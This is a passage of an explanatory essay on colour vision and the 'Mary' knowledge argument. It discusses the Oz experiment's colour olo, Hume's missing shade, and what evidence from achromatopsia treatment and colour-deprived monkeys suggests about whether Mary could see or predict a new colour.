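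The vision scientist John Barbur objected in the press that olo is not a new colour but a more saturated green. The researchers describe it similarly, as a blue-green of unprecedented saturation. Olo is new in its position in colour space, because no ordinary light produces those cone responses or that appearance. But its hue is familiar, and everyone who saw it could describe it with words they already had.

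Olo extends the existing colour space without adding a dimension. Fred's extra colour would be new in a stronger sense, because no increase in the saturation of red₁ would turn it into red₂.

Hume's man imagines a shade between two blues he has seen, whereas olo is more vivid than any teal anyone had seen before. Its discoverers could calculate the cone responses, so they knew roughly where it would be in colour space before they saw it. A description can give some idea of olo to a reader who has never seen it, but only if they have seen teal, because they have to imagine a vivid teal and make it more vivid still.

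### How close any of this comes to Mary

None of these people or animals was in Mary's situation:

| Who received the signal | Had they seen colour before? | How they differ from Mary |
|---|---|---|
| People treated for achromatopsia | No | Many of their cones may have died, and the rest never worked |
| Dalton and Sam | Yes, some colours | They cannot describe what they see |
| Children with late-treated cataracts | Probably, as blurs | Coloured light had always reached their cones |
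| Blind people with phosphenes | Yes, in the cases described | Their brains developed with normal sight |
| Oz participants | Yes | They already knew colours similar to olo |

Only the people with achromatopsia had clearly never seen a colour. The two London children who improved had an orderly map of cone signals in their visual cortex, but there is no evidence that they saw colours as other people do. The right signal from the eye may therefore not be enough, and a stimulator for Mary might also have to change how her brain uses that signal.

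This would not necessarily apply to Mary as Jackson described her, because her cones have sent signals to her brain all her life. The closest evidence on the effects of an upbringing like hers comes from monkeys. In 2004 Yoichi Sugita reported raising infant monkeys for almost a year in a room lit by only one wavelength at a time, so they could not compare colours within a scene as other monkeys do. They could later learn to match colours, but they judged similarities between colours differently from other monkeys and were bad at recognising a surface's colour when the lighting changed. If a childhood among greys had a similar effect, Mary might see colours on her release, but not quite the ones her books describe.

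Jackson could avoid the problem by stipulating that Mary's brain is normal, without weakening the knowledge argument. The problem matters more to the question of whether a real person could find out what red looks like in this way. It also makes it harder for Mary to name her first colour, because she would need to have studied how her own unusual brain responds as well as how other people's do.

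No participant was asked to study a complete account of colour vision and predict what they would see. The Oz equipment may make such a test possible without surgery. Fong and colleagues suggest using it to stimulate some of a colour-blind person's cones as if they contained the missing pigment. A colour-blind vision scientist could write down beforehand what red and green should look like, then see whether the square matched the prediction or looked only like speckles in colours they already knew.
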